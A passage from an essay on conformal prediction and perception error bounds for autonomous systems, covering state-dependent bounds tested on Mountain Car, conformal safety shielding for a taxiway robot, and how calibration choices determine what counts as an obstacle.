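Conformal prediction uses a network's past errors to set a bound that a new error will stay within with a stated probability. Engineers collect examples for which they know the truth, called calibration data, and sort the network's errors on them from smallest to largest. With *N* examples and a permitted failure rate α, the bound is the error in position (*N* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. For 99 examples and a failure rate of 5 per cent, this is the 95th smallest error.

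If a new example is exchangeable with the old ones, the network's error on it will be within this bound with a probability of at least 95 per cent, however the network works. Examples are exchangeable if their order does not affect their joint probability. In practice, engineers usually must sample all the examples in the same way to meet this condition.

A moving car needs a bound on perception error that holds for a whole journey. If each of 90 readings independently had a 95 per cent chance of being within its bound, all 90 would be within bounds on only about 1 per cent of journeys. In *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025) therefore base the bound on the largest error in each run. Because perception is worse in some places than in others, they divide the possible states into regions and give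 each an equal share of the permitted failure rate. A program then works out every state the car could reach if its perception errors stay within the bounds.

In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) let the shares differ between regions. They tested both versions on Mountain Car, a standard simulated problem in which an underpowered car must build momentum to climb a hill. A network estimated the car's position from a picture, and the simulator supplied the true position. The target was 95 per cent, and the errors stayed within the bounds for the entire run in 94.7 to 96.1 per cent of 2,000 test runs, depending on the number of regions and how the shares were divided.

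The researchers blurred the pictures in these runs, although the network had learned from sharp ones. The bounds still held because the calibration runs had the same blur. The bounds might not hold in fog, or if the starting positions were sampled differently. Waite and colleagues also assume that the same controller produces all the runs, because a different controller could take the car to places where perception is worse.

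*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie et al., 2025) uses conformal prediction to restrict a system's actions while it is running. In the simulation, a small robot stands in for an aircraft that must follow the centre line of a taxiway. For each camera image, a network produces a set of possible states, drawn from 15 combinations of position and heading. A filter called a shield then permits only actions that are safe enough in every state in the set.

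Scarbro and colleagues tested probabilities of 95, 99 and 99.5 per cent that the set includes the true state. Higher probabilities made the robot less likely to leave the taxiway or turn too far, but they also made the sets larger, so the robot more often had no permitted action. The researchers do not claim that 95 per cent coverage makes the robot 95 per cent safe. The method assumes calibration data from a robot that chooses its actions at random, and a robot with a shield will encounter a different mix of states. The researchers leave a guarantee for the robot with imperfect perception to future work.

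For the imaginary detector, even correct coverage could be misleading. The symbol is right about whether there is an obstacle in 97.8 per cent of situations, so a system that relies on it exceeds a target of 95 per cent, even though the symbol is wrong about 99 of the 100 bags. The target would permit 500 errors, and all 500 could be missed obstacles, half of the obstacles in the example.

Engineers could set a separate target for obstacles. A 95 per cent target would then permit at most 50 misses among the 1,000 obstacles. But engineers would have to identify the obstacles in the calibration data, so they would first need to decide whether bags count as obstacles.

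Coverage also depends on how often each kind of situation occurs. On a windy day with 1,000 bags instead of 100, the symbol would agree with the truth in only 89.8 per cent of situations, below the 95 per cent target. The detector would be the same, but the calibration data would no longer represent conditions on the road.

### Where the obstacles come from

In each method, something outside the calculation decides which situations contain an obstacle.

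| Method | What decides whether there is an obstacle | What the result covers |
|---|---|---|
| Specification network | A second network, trained on labels | Every image, or those similar to the training images |
| Con_spec | Captions and a list of rival concepts | The chosen scope |
| Confusion matrix | Labels in the evaluation data | Situations like those in the data, with independent errors |
| Perception contract | A simulator | The environments in which conformance holds |
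| Conformal prediction | Labels or a simulator | Situations sampled like the calibration data |

The conditions in the last column resemble Dretske's channel conditions, but engineers can choose theirs because they are not trying to explain original content. They can write the conditions down and check whether a particular road meets them.

They can also replace an absolute linking assumption with a measured one. Instead of assuming that the detector never misses, they can claim that the symbol agrees with the labels at a certain rate under certain conditions. This is an improvement because the claim is testable, but the rate still depends on how the labelling instructions define an obstacle.
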